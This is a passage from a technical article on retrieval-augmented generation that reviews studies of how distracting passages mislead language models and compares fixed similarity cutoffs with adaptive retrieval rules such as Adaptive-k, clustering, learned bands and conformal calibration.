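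A better retriever also finds the right passage more often, so it doesn't necessarily make the whole system worse. But the wrong passages it returns are harder to recognise, and their high scores don't help identify them.

The results suggest that to mislead a model, a passage must offer something that looks like an answer as well as share the question's subject. The search that avoided the answer found passages that were less distracting than those from ordinary retrieval. Among the written passages, those on a related topic distracted least and those making uncertain claims distracted most.

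### When the right passage is also present

A model could perhaps ignore a misleading passage if the correct one were next to it. Amiraz and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, the set of Google queries that includes the moon question. They called a passage weakly distracting if its effect was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. They paired the correct passage with either a weak or a hard distractor, tried both orders and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the correct passage alone, then how many percentage points each kind of distractor lowered it, with the smallest models first.

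| Language model | Correct with the right passage alone | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

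One hard distractor lowers performance by 6 to 12 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 5.4 for a weak one. The largest model is among the least affected, but a single hard distractor still lowers its performance by 6 points.

In one example, Falcon-3-3B was asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, the model still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. It answered correctly when the second passage was instead about other Willie Nelson songs in other films.

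The misleading passage in the same example had a distracting effect of 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B but only 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Across all passages, rankings by distracting effect correlated strongly between models, and Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect is largely a property of the passage. That conclusion holds better for which passages are more distracting than others than for how much a passage distracts a particular model.

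These experiments rank passages within a query and don't apply a cutoff to their scores. But for any one query, a cutoff on the retriever's score removes the lowest-ranked passages first, and those are the least distracting.

### Similarity to the question

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to 2,766 problems from eleven datasets. The datasets cover question answering from documents, reasoning, alignment (including social bias) and the use of software tools. The added text was random documents, random chat histories or "hard negatives", which look relevant to the problem but don't help solve it. To test the effect of similarity directly, they computed the cosine similarity between each problem and its distractor and sorted the pairs into five bins by score.

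Accuracy fell from the least similar bin to the most similar one, while the number of reasoning tokens rose. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models were checking whether the similar text was useful. Distractor length doesn't explain the extra reasoning, since longer distractors went with slightly shorter outputs.

However, the bins mix random text with hard negatives, and for many of the datasets a language model was told to write hard negatives that would make the problem harder. If these hard negatives fill the upper bins, part of the trend reflects how they were written rather than their similarity. Comparing the bins within one kind of distractor would separate the two effects.

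The results by type of distractor are easier to interpret. MuSiQue and MultiHop-RAG are the two datasets closest to ordinary RAG. Their questions require facts from several documents, and their hard negatives came with the datasets rather than being generated for this experiment. The table gives scores from 0 to 100.

| Model | MuSiQue: clean | Random documents | Hard negatives | MultiHop-RAG: clean | Random documents | Hard negatives |
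|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 | 75.8 | 66.0 | 29.0 |
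| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 | 45.0 | 8.1 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 26.0 |

Hard negatives did more harm than random documents in 13 of the 14 comparisons, often by a wide margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2 points on MuSiQue with random documents and 50 with hard negatives. The exception is DeepSeek-R1 on MultiHop-RAG, which lost 29 points with random documents and 7 with hard negatives.

Lee and colleagues report declines of up to 80% over all eleven datasets, but this figure depends on their use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B falls from 32.4 to 6.3 on that mean, largely because it scored 0.8 on one of the tool-use tests. Its ordinary mean falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a still severe decline of about 45%, and the conditions stay in the same order.

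More reasoning didn't restore the accuracy lost to hard negatives. When Lee and colleagues generated five answers per question with hard negatives in the prompt and sorted them by length, the longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark they tried. Larger models were less distracted, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 performed almost identically.

### Similarity to the right passage

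Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, varied how similar the distractors were to the target problem while keeping the question and the number of distractors fixed. They first used artificial problems for precise control. Each prompt contained one target problem and several others of the same type, and repeated the target question at the end. Similar distractors shared the target's subject but needed a different solution, while dissimilar ones differed in both subject and solution. Five open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, each answered 200 questions per condition.

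On arithmetic word problems, average accuracy was 87.8% with dissimilar distractors and 79.7% with similar ones. The gap was much larger on analogy problems, where the model had to infer from examples how to alter a code, for instance by putting an exclamation mark before it. Accuracy there fell from 52.3% to 21.0% because the examples in the similar distractors followed competing rules.

In the third task, the model had to follow a chain of transformations between invented substances, such as the sediment "Wesalu" turning into "Wigaha". Here, by contrast, similar distractors raised average accuracy from 93.8% to 97.8%, and four of the five models improved. Gupta and colleagues point out that the names in the question identify the right chain, so other chains from the same field offer no competing answer.

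This agrees with the finding that passages on a related topic distract models less than passages containing a plausible wrong answer. Passages with a plausible wrong answer have to be similar to the question, so similarity is a rough sign that a passage may mislead a model. But similarity isn't the cause, and a cosine score can't separate harmless passages on the right topic from those that offer a wrong answer.

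Gupta and colleagues then used real documents. CUAD contains questions about commercial contracts, which the model answers by extracting the relevant clause. QASPER contains questions about research papers on language processing. The distractors were chunks from other contracts in CUAD and whole papers in QASPER. For the similar condition, the researchers used an OpenAI encoder to find the nearest neighbours of the target chunk or paper. The table shows F1 scores averaged across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 100.

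| Dataset | Distractors added | F1 with random or dissimilar distractors | F1 with similar distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD | 0 | 74.4 | – |
| CUAD | 4 | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| CUAD | 19 | 58.5 | 47.4 |
| CUAD | 49 | 47.5 | 37.2 |
| QASPER | 0 | 45.7 | – |
| QASPER | 2 | 37.1 | 33.7 |
| QASPER | 4 | 33.1 | 29.8 |
| QASPER | 6 | 23.7 | 20.9 |

In CUAD, 19 similar chunks lowered scores as much as 49 random ones. With four distractors, each similar chunk lowered the score by about 2.8 points on average, and each random chunk by about 1.2. The strongest commercial models in the test also scored lower when distractors were added. GPT-5 scored 68.5 with the target chunk alone, 49.5 with 19 random chunks added, and 35.3 when the 19 were similar.

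On QASPER, using similar rather than dissimilar distractors lowered scores by only about 3 points, while adding six dissimilar distractors lowered them by 22. The distractors were whole papers, which are far longer than chunks, so the amount of text probably mattered more here than its subject.

Neither dataset reproduces a cutoff exactly. The experiment measures how close a distractor is to the correct passage, whereas a cutoff measures how close it is to the query. A distractor close to one is often close to the other, but a lunar soil passage can be closer to a short question than to the answer passage. A "random" contract chunk is also still contract language, so it might pass a moderate cutoff.

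Some of the random chunks may contain text that resembles an answer. When Gupta and colleagues selected similar chunks, they excluded clauses of the kind the question asks about, but they do not mention doing this for random chunks. If they did not, the random chunks for a question about which state's law governs a contract would sometimes include another contract's governing-law clause, and would do so more often as the number of chunks grows.

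### Whether random text can help

Before these tests, Shi and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* that adding an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems sharply lowered models' accuracy. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) later found in *The Power of Noise* that passages related to the question but lacking the answer lowered accuracy, whereas adding random documents sometimes raised it. If random documents generally had this effect, a cutoff would remove some text that improves accuracy.

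Later work has confirmed the first half of that result, as the comparisons above show, but the second half has not held as a general rule. *The Distracting Effect*, which shares two authors with *The Power of Noise*, cites the earlier paper only for the weaker claim that random passages do not degrade answers. Even that claim fails in the 2026 experiments, where random documents lowered the average score of all seven models that Lee and colleagues tested, and random contract chunks lowered the score of all four models that Gupta and colleagues tested.

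The amount of text may explain part of the disagreement. The random documents in *Lost in the Noise* mostly come to more than 12,000 tokens per question, as much as 15 chunks of OpenAI's default size. A few short passages may not have the same effect. In the chain problems, adding four unrelated chains to the target raised the five models' average accuracy from 93.3% to 96.2%, but adding 49 lowered it to 78.6%. Most of the gain from four chains came from Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 80.0% to 93.5%. The extra chains may have helped it by serving as examples of the type of problem, but this is a guess, and random documents in a RAG prompt would not provide such examples.

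Random text also had an apparent benefit unrelated to finding answers. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro requests worded to get around its safety training, it refused 38% of them in a clean prompt and 49% with random documents added. But gpt-oss-120b refused slightly fewer with the random documents, so there is no good case for leaving noise in a prompt on purpose.

*NanoKnow* tests the nanochat models, which are very small (0.56 to 2.2 billion parameters) but whose pre-training text is entirely public. Gu and colleagues could therefore search that text to check which questions it answers. Accuracy fell as they added more non-relevant documents to the prompt, and it also depended on where the answer document stood among them. This happened even for questions whose answers had appeared in the training text.

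Models this small are a weak guide to how a commercial system would perform. The smallest ones answered only 2% to 3% of the Google questions correctly even when the prompt contained the answer, so distractors could lower their accuracy only slightly. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became less accurate on contracts as the number of distractors grew. All the commercial models in these studies date from 2025, and newer ones may cope better.

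### What a cutoff removes and what it leaves

For accidental noise, then, the second premise is wrong about which text misleads models. As τ rises, a cutoff removes random passages first, then loosely related ones and only then the near-answers, so the text it removes first tends to do the least harm per passage. In the moon example, it removes the sourdough recipe and keeps the Apollo 16 passage.

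This is worse if the collection doesn't contain the answer or the search doesn't find it. The near-answer may then be the only chunk above τ, so the model receives one plausible passage and nothing that contradicts it. A developer who tested the cutoff only on questions with a known answer in the collection would never notice this.

One alternative is to make the model less distractible. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions paired with highly distracting passages. On prompts from Natural Questions where no passage contained the answer, this raised accuracy from 12.8% to 32.0%, while training on ordinary reranked results raised it to only 19.9%. When the answer was present, the model trained on distracting passages was slightly less accurate than the one trained on reranked results (59.8% against 63.2%), but both did better than the untrained model (56.7%).

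Defenders of the cutoff can reply that harm should be measured in total rather than per passage, because a system that retrieves 20 chunks may have one useful chunk and 19 weak ones. In the contract test, cutting random distractors from 19 to 4 would recover about 11 points of F1. With chunks of 800 tokens, it would also save 12,000 tokens per query, reducing the operator's bill and the user's wait.

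This is a good reason to remove weak passages, particularly in systems with a large k. It is less clearly a reason to use a cutoff, since lowering k from 20 to 5 removes just as many chunks without requiring a choice of τ. A cutoff can do better when the number of useful chunks varies from query to query, if the scores separate those chunks from the rest. A system that already passes only three to five chunks to the model has less to gain, and one near-answer among them can mislead the model more than all the weak matches together.

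Accuracy depends on the kind of distractor as well as the number of passages. Lee and colleagues mixed different kinds of distractor while holding their total length constant, and the mixtures that included hard negatives lowered accuracy more than those without. Some learned selection methods therefore drop passages at both ends of the score range. High-scoring noise occurs by accident, but an attacker can deliberately plant a document that nearly answers the question.

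## What a cutoff costs in lost evidence, and rules that adapt it to the query

The third premise, that useful text scores at or above the cutoff, fails for several common kinds of evidence. A cutoff high enough to remove much noise therefore usually removes some of the answers too. The loss can grow abruptly. In one controlled experiment, raising the cutoff by 0.1 from a harmless level eliminated most of the system's correct answers. Several newer rules adapt the cutoff to each query to prevent this. But most of them always return something, so they lose the main strength of a fixed cutoff, the ability to return nothing when the collection holds no answer.

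### Useful chunks that score low

A chunk can score low because it uses different words from the question. A bank customer may write that "the machine ate my card" when the manual has a page on "retained payment instruments". Encoders bridge many such differences, but not all. *Cluster-based Adaptive Retrieval* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested 600 queries about the developer documentation of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Each query had one correct document, which appeared in the top three results for 97% of the 300 clean queries but only 60% of the 300 paraphrased ones. Part of this gap comes from how the queries were chosen, because the clean set contained only queries that another encoder had already handled well.

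A long chunk can score low even when one of its sentences answers the question exactly. Suppose a chunk has ten sentences and its vector is the average of theirs. The sentence with the answer has a cosine of 0.8 with the query, the other nine have 0.2, and any two sentences have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. The average cosine with the query is then (0.8 + 9 × 0.2)/10 = 0.26, and the averaged vector has length √0.55 ≈ 0.74, so the chunk's cosine is 0.26/0.74 ≈ 0.35. A cutoff of 0.5 would remove this chunk, though it would keep the sentence with the answer if the system had stored it alone. Real encoders don't just average sentences, but they also have to fit the whole chunk into one vector. Smaller chunks reduce the problem, but they can separate a sentence that begins with "He" from the one that names the person.

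Questions that need several steps cause a third kind of loss. Take the query "How many people live in the home town of the first person on the moon?" and these four chunks, with invented scores:

| Chunk | Score |
|---|---|
| "Neil Armstrong, the first person to walk on the moon, came from Wapakoneta, Ohio." | 0.78 |
| "Twelve people have walked on the moon." | 0.66 |
| "Houston, the home of mission control, has over two million residents." | 0.55 |
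| "Wapakoneta has about 10,000 residents." | 0.41 |

A cutoff of 0.5 removes the last chunk. The prompt then contains the name of the town, but the only population in it is Houston's. The second document scores low because the question doesn't contain "Wapakoneta", the word that links the two documents. No single cutoff can keep both documents and remove the two distractors. A system could instead read the first chunk and then search for the population of Wapakoneta, which should give the second document a high score.

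When a question needs facts from more than one document, some of the evidence can rank far down. Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, tested 100 such questions from the HotpotQA dataset, each with around 110,000 tokens of text to search. The highest-ranked 0.7% of the text included 69% of the relevant documents on average, and the highest-ranked 3.5% included 85%. Even the top 36% missed almost 5% of them. Jansen op de Haar, Stähle and Gatti (2026), in *GuidedRAG*, found that when a question is about two people or places, cosine similarity often favours one and neglects the other.

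### Raising the cutoff in steps

Guo, Gao and Bogner (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption*, measured how answers change as a cutoff rises. They put 2,606 questions from CRAG, a public benchmark, to a RAG system that the Software Improvement Group, a Dutch consultancy, had built for its own documents. The collection held about 500,000 chunks of 320 tokens. The system used e5-large-v2 as its encoder and Llama 3.1 8B as its language model, and could retrieve up to 150 chunks per question. They ran each setting ten times, and another language model judged the answers.

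With the original cutoff of 0.58, the system answered 23.75% of the questions correctly. The changes in the table are relative to that baseline.

| Cutoff | Correct answers | Change in accuracy | Change in energy use | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 23.75% | – | – | – |
| 0.68 | – | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| 0.78 | about 24.2% | +1.7% | −20.7% | −24.8% |
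| 0.88 | about 6.8% | −71.3% | −51.0% | −42.0% |

A cutoff of 0.78 gave about 11 more correct answers out of 2,606. At 0.88, the system lost about 440 of its original 619 correct answers.

The drop is so sudden because this encoder gives retrieved chunks very similar scores. In tests by Raelijohn and colleagues, almost all the scores were above 0.75, so raising the cutoff from 0.58 to 0.68 changes very little. Guo and colleagues found a mean similarity of 0.78 in a sample of 100 queries, so a cutoff of 0.78 falls near the middle of the range. A cutoff of 0.88 is probably above most of the range and would leave many questions with little or no evidence.

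The result at 0.78 supports using a cutoff, but only a well-chosen one. Guo and colleagues picked that value after looking at the scores of queries from the same benchmark. The gain in accuracy disappeared when they used the same cutoff with a smaller encoder from the same family, and they advise developers to recalculate the cutoff after changing encoders. The low baseline may also hide some of the harm from the cutoff, since removing evidence for a question the system already got wrong doesn't lower its accuracy. With up to 150 chunks per question, there was also much more noise to remove than in a system that retrieves five.

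In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG*, Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much relevant evidence a similarity cutoff discards. They split documents from NeuCLIR, a test collection of news articles, into 500-character snippets and had a language model label which ones supported an answer. A cosine cutoff of 0.50 kept 76% of the relevant snippets on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between queries. At 0.60, the average fell to 43%.

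The cutoff of 0.50 was hardly better than top-k. It removed 35% of the text, while top-k, which kept the best 30 snippets per query, removed 30% and also preserved 76% of the relevant ones.

### When the collection holds no answer

Cutoffs work best when the retrieved documents contain no useful evidence. *RAG based Question-Answering for Contextual Response Prediction System* (Veturi, Vaichal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that suggests replies for customer service agents at The Home Depot, a hardware chain. Customers often write "Hello" or "Bye", or ask about something unrelated to the company. Of the articles retrieved for such messages, 98.59% had a cosine similarity below 0.7. For valid questions about the company, 88.96% of the retrieved articles scored above 0.7. Veturi and colleagues concluded that 0.7 is an effective cutoff for deciding when the model needs documents.

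Whether that separation is good enough depends on how common irrelevant messages are. If 900 of 1,000 messages are valid questions and the system retrieves one article per message, then at the measured rates the cutoff blocks about 99 articles for the 100 irrelevant messages and about 99 for the valid questions. Half of the blocked articles would therefore have been retrieved for valid questions, though some of these may be poor matches that deserve removal. The cutoff may also keep fewer than 88.96% of the articles retrieved for customers' own questions, because the company's test data included 4,785 questions that a language model had written from the articles. Such questions probably share more wording with the articles than customers' messages do.

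Unanswerable questions are harder to screen out when they are on the same subject as the collection. Jansen op de Haar and colleagues used 300 Wikipedia articles about the Roman Empire and 540 questions about things that do not appear in them. At a cutoff of 0.83, most of the chunks retrieved for answerable questions passed, but so did 19% to 28% of those retrieved for unanswerable ones, depending on the retrieval method. The researchers consider 0.83 a sensible compromise because a higher value would lose more relevant chunks.

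Letting through a quarter of the chunks can affect far more than a quarter of the questions. If a system retrieves five chunks per question and 25% of them pass, each unanswerable question has 1.25 chunks on average. Between 25% and 100% of these questions could have at least one chunk in the prompt, depending on how the passing chunks are distributed. The test may also be easier than ordinary use, because a question about a person missing from the collection should match less closely than a question about an unrecorded detail, such as the birthplace, of a person who is in it.

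Jansen op de Haar and colleagues propose asking users to name the person or place they mean before the search begins. The system then searches only the chunks that an earlier step has tagged with that name, and if there are none, it treats the question as unanswerable. This worked for all the unanswerable questions in their test, which by design concerned missing names. It also improved ordinary retrieval, with the top five chunks containing the required fact for 68.2% of questions, compared with 59.7% without the restriction. But it requires reliable tags and a user who can supply the name.

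### What to do when nothing survives

An empty result can mean that the collection lacks the answer or that the cutoff removed it. The empty list alone doesn't show which, so the system should say that it found no sufficiently close match and invite the user to rephrase the question or give more detail. It shouldn't claim that the information doesn't exist. In Veturi and colleagues' example, the system responds to an out-of-domain message by guiding the customer towards a relevant question. A greeting needs no documents, so the model can reply to it directly.

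A system that lets the model answer a factual question from memory at this point should tell users, because they may otherwise assume the answer comes from the documents.

Before returning an empty result, the system can correct the query's spelling or reword it and search again with the same cutoff. Taguchi and colleagues suggest a similar step for queries with typing errors, which can distort similarity scores. Lowering the cutoff for the second search is riskier because it readmits the weak matches the cutoff was meant to exclude. Developers should also record the share of answerable questions that produce an empty result, since a rise may be the first sign that the cutoff no longer suits the encoder or the collection.

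### Cutting at the largest gap

The simplest adaptive rule looks for a sudden drop in the list of scores. Taguchi and colleagues call theirs Adaptive-k. For each query, the system:

1. computes the similarity between the query and every candidate chunk;
2. sorts the scores from highest to lowest, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_N;
3. calculates each gap, gᵢ = sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁, within the top 90% of the list;
4. finds the largest gap and keeps all the chunks above it;
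5. adds the next five chunks as a buffer.

If the chunks score 0.84, 0.82, 0.81, 0.63, 0.62 and continue down in small steps, the largest gap is the 0.18 between the third and fourth chunks. The system keeps the first three chunks and then adds five more. The 90% limit is needed because the largest gap sometimes falls among the least relevant chunks, and cutting there would keep almost everything.

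This rule can handle both easy and hard queries, which no single cutoff could do. If all the scores for a query change from s to as + b, with a positive, every gap is multiplied by a and the largest one stays in the same place. A hard query with scores of 0.58, 0.56, 0.55 and 0.37 therefore gets the same cut as the easy one above. But for the same reason, the rule returns chunks even when all the scores are too low. Even a nonsensical query has a largest gap, and the system returns the chunks above it.

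The buffer protects evidence that lies just below the gap. In the Wapakoneta example, the gaps are 0.12, 0.11 and 0.14, so the cut removes the chunk with the town's population. The buffer restores it if at most four other chunks score between 0.41 and 0.55, but a large collection could have hundreds in that range.

Adaptive-k works best when the amount of relevant evidence varies widely. Taguchi and colleagues tested it on HoloBench, which has questions, such as which colleges in California have more than 10,000 students, whose answers are lists or totals. Each question came with 100,000 tokens of text, and the experimenters controlled how many of those tokens were relevant. The table gives the percentage of relevant chunks retrieved with the encoder bge-large-en-v1.5.

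| Relevant tokens | Adaptive-k | Fixed 10,000 tokens | Fixed 25,000 tokens | Fixed 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 75.7 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 86.8 |
| 10,000 | 68.5 | 59.1 | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| 25,000 | 66.2 | 28.8 | 68.1 | 86.9 |
| 50,000 | 67.4 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 76.9 |

Its recall stays near 70% as the relevant share grows tenfold, while the recall of a small fixed allowance falls sharply. Retrieving a fixed 50,000 tokens always finds more of the relevant text, but at least 80% of what it retrieves is irrelevant when only 5,000 or 10,000 tokens are relevant.

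Adaptive-k gave little benefit on questions with short factual answers. Taguchi and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, it led to 63 correct answers, compared with 60 for a fixed allowance of 1,000 tokens and 66 for one of 5,000. On Natural Questions, the figures were 54, 54 and 59. Adaptive-k retrieved about as much text as the 1,000-token allowance on both sets.

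The choice of encoder made an even bigger difference. On HotpotQA, Adaptive-k retrieved only 5.5% of the relevant documents with gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct, compared with 70.8% with bge-large-en-v1.5. On HoloBench, gte-Qwen2 did better. Taguchi and colleagues could not establish why, though they suspect chunk length, chunks that break off mid-sentence and the encoders' training data. They also acknowledge that someone could craft a chunk to create a misleading gap.

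### Clustering the distances

Cluster-based Adaptive Retrieval (CAR), the method that Xu and colleagues developed at Coinbase, groups the scores before choosing where to cut. It works with distances, so a low value means a close match:

1. The system retrieves the N closest candidates and rescales their distances so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1.
2. A clustering algorithm groups candidates whose distances are similar and whose ranks are close.
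3. Each rank i at which a new cluster begins is a possible place to cut. Its score is gᵢ/g_max + i/N, where gᵢ is the jump in distance at that rank and g_max is the largest such jump.
4. The system cuts just before the rank with the highest score. If there is only one cluster, it keeps all N candidates.

The term i/N raises the score of later cuts, so that a large early gap doesn't remove too many documents. Suppose N = 10 and new clusters begin at rank 3, with a jump of 0.30, and at rank 9, with a jump of 0.25. The cut at rank 3 scores 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 and the cut at rank 9 scores 0.83 + 0.9 = 1.73, so CAR keeps eight documents. A rule that cuts at the largest gap would keep two.

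Xu and colleagues compared CAR with fixed values of k on the Coinbase queries. They summarised the results with a trade-off efficiency score, which is accuracy (the share of queries whose correct document was returned) divided by ln(1 + the average number of documents returned).

| Queries | Rule | Correct document found | Documents returned | Trade-off score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | top 3 | 97% | 3.0 | 0.700 |
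| Clean | top 10 | 100% | 10.0 | 0.417 |
| Clean | CAR | 98% | 2.1 | 0.866 |
| Paraphrased | top 3 | 60% | 3.0 | 0.433 |
| Paraphrased | top 10 | 87% | 10.0 | 0.363 |
| Paraphrased | CAR | 69% | 3.5 | 0.459 |

CAR has the best trade-off score in both halves of the table, but the measure undervalues lost evidence. A rule that returned one document per query and was right 60% of the time would score 0.60/ln 2 = 0.866, the same as CAR scored on clean queries, where it found the correct document 98% of the time. On the paraphrased queries, CAR missed the correct document 31% of the time, compared with 13% for the top ten. Most developers would probably accept six or seven extra documents per query to reduce those misses.

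On MultiHop-RAG, CAR's trade-off score was at most 0.02 higher than that of the best fixed k, and with one of the four encoders the two scores were equal.

The results from Coinbase's search bar are stronger evidence for the method. Over 1,400 real queries, CAR reduced an initial 40 documents to 15.6 on average and cut tokens by about 60%. The hallucination score, which a software library calculated by checking answers against the retrieved text, was 0.10 with CAR, 0.12 with all 40 documents and 0.16 with a fixed 16. CAR and the fixed 16 used almost the same amount of text, so the difference between their scores suggests that varying the number of documents by query helps. However, Xu and colleagues were evaluating their employer's product, and nobody has published an independent replication on Coinbase's data.

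Like Adaptive-k, CAR cannot return an empty result. Rescaling the distances discards how far the closest document is from the query. If the clustering method finds no boundary in a list of poor matches whose distances rise smoothly, the system would return all N documents.

### A learned band

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, train a small neural network to choose both a lower and an upper limit. They call the method LDAR, for "learning distraction-aware retrieval". The network sees only the list of similarity scores and never the text. It outputs two quantiles between 0 and 1, q_L and q_U. With the N passages sorted from least to most similar, the system keeps those in positions ℓ to u, where

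ℓ = max(1, ⌊N · q_L⌋) and u = max(ℓ, ⌊N · q_U⌋)

and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With N = 200, q_L = 0.60 and q_U = 0.95, it keeps passages 120 to 190. This removes the 119 least similar passages and also the 10 most similar, which are sometimes the most distracting. Because u can't be smaller than ℓ, at least one passage always survives.

During training, the network tries bands on questions with known answers. The language model answers each question from the selected passages, and if the answer is correct, the training algorithm makes the network more likely to choose that band again. The network therefore adapts to a particular language model, including how easily that model gets distracted.

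Shim and colleagues tested the method on LaRA, a benchmark built from novels, financial statements and academic papers. Three of its four tasks ask questions that the text answers. In the fourth, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should decline to give one. The table shows average scores for texts of about 128,000 tokens, first for five open models and then for four commercial ones from OpenAI and Google. The last two columns show scores for the fourth task alone.

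| Method | All tasks, open | All tasks, commercial | No answer, open | No answer, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
| Top 25 | 53.9 | 64.8 | 65.1 | 55.6 |
| Full text | 43.7 | 70.0 | 49.5 | 58.4 |
| Adaptive-k | 41.1 | 57.8 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Learned band | 61.6 | 76.2 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

The learned band has the best overall average for both open and commercial models. It used about 25% of the text with the open models and 52% with the commercial ones, far more than the few chunks a typical RAG system passes to the model. Adaptive-k did poorly. When the commercial models had to locate a single fact, it used 40% of the text and scored 64.4, hardly better than the 61.7 scored by the top five passages with only 3% of the text.

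Shim and colleagues found that the learned band narrows when some passages match the query closely and widens when none do. It therefore tends to return more text as the matches get weaker, whereas a fixed cutoff returns less. Widening makes sense if the answer is somewhere in the text, as it was for every training question. If it isn't, the model gets more distractors, and both groups of models declined less often with the learned band than with the top five passages.

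Training on unanswerable questions didn't solve this. When Shim and colleagues included the fourth task in training, the network learned to select nothing useful, or passages irrelevant to the question, because the model then declined to answer, which earned the reward. They therefore used that task only for testing. A developer who tunes an ordinary cutoff on unanswerable questions alone can run into the same problem, because the highest cutoff will always look best.

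### Choosing the cutoff from labelled examples

Conformal calibration approaches the problem from the other side. The developer first decides how much relevant evidence the system may lose, then uses labelled examples to find the cutoff that respects this limit. Chakraborty and colleagues apply the method to retrieved snippets. The developer:

1. collects n chunks that are known to be relevant to their queries;
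2. computes a distance for each, such as 1 − cosine, and sorts them from smallest to largest;
3. chooses α, the acceptable share of relevant chunks lost;
4. takes the distance in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the limit, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up;
5. keeps any new chunk whose distance is no greater than that limit.

Suppose nine relevant chunks have cosines of 0.86, 0.81, 0.79, 0.74, 0.72, 0.69, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.47, and losing 20% of relevant chunks is acceptable. Then (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth-highest cosine, 0.58. A new relevant chunk from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places among the nine existing scores. Only the bottom two places are below 0.58, so the new chunk has at least an 80% chance of passing.

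For α = 0.1, the cutoff falls to 0.47. For α = 0.05, the formula requires a tenth score, but there are only nine, so no cutoff can give the guarantee. The developer must either keep everything or label more chunks, for a total of at least 19.

The guarantee is useful because it holds for any encoder and any distribution of scores. But it relies on exchangeability, which means that new relevant chunks and the labelled ones must behave as if they came from a single shuffled pile. The guarantee is also an average, so a system can reach 90% overall by keeping 95% of relevant chunks for the easy 80% of queries and 70% for the hard 20%. Questions that need two chunks can fail if either one is missing. If each chunk has an independent 90% chance of being kept, both are kept 81% of the time.

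The guarantee does not cover harmful chunks. The calculation does not use their scores, so a poisoned document with a cosine of 0.83 passes the example's cutoff of 0.58. A smaller α protects relevant evidence better, but it does so by lowering the cutoff, which also admits more irrelevant and harmful chunks.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested calibrated cutoffs on queries about topics that did not appear in the calibration data. The cutoffs kept at least the target share of relevant snippets at every level they tried. On NeuCLIR, answers generated without filtering had an F1 of 0.69 against facts that people had marked as important. With α = 0.05, the filter removed 22% of the text and F1 rose to 0.72. With α = 0.20, it removed 53% and F1 was 0.68, which was not significantly different from the unfiltered result.

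Calibration does not make the scores better at separating relevant snippets from irrelevant ones, because it still produces a single cosine cutoff for all queries. With a target of keeping 90% of the relevant snippets, the calibrated cutoff removed 35% of the text. The uncalibrated cutoff of 0.50 removed the same amount but kept only 76% of the relevant snippets. Two cutoffs on the same scores that remove the same amount of text should keep the same snippets, so the difference probably comes from how the two percentages were averaged, or from a different encoder, rather than from calibration.

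In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) calibrated a filter on the scores of BM25, a standard keyword search method, with α = 0.1 and ten retrieved chunks per question. The filter improved the consistency of the answers, as judged by GPT-3.5, on only nine of thirteen datasets. It raised consistency by at most 6.5 percentage points, on ExpertQA.

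On two sets of financial questions, the filter lowered consistency from 65.3% to 49.7% (TAT-QA) and from 59.7% to 49.5% (FinQA). BM25 often left the correct chunk out of its top ten, so the calibration data contained only the correct chunks that were easy to find. The resulting cutoff left 39% of TAT-QA questions and 24% of FinQA questions with no chunks. Geissler and colleagues recommend measuring the share of questions that keep at least one chunk before relying on the guarantee. If that share is well below 1 − α, the retriever is probably unsuitable for this kind of filter.

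### Filtering claims in the answer

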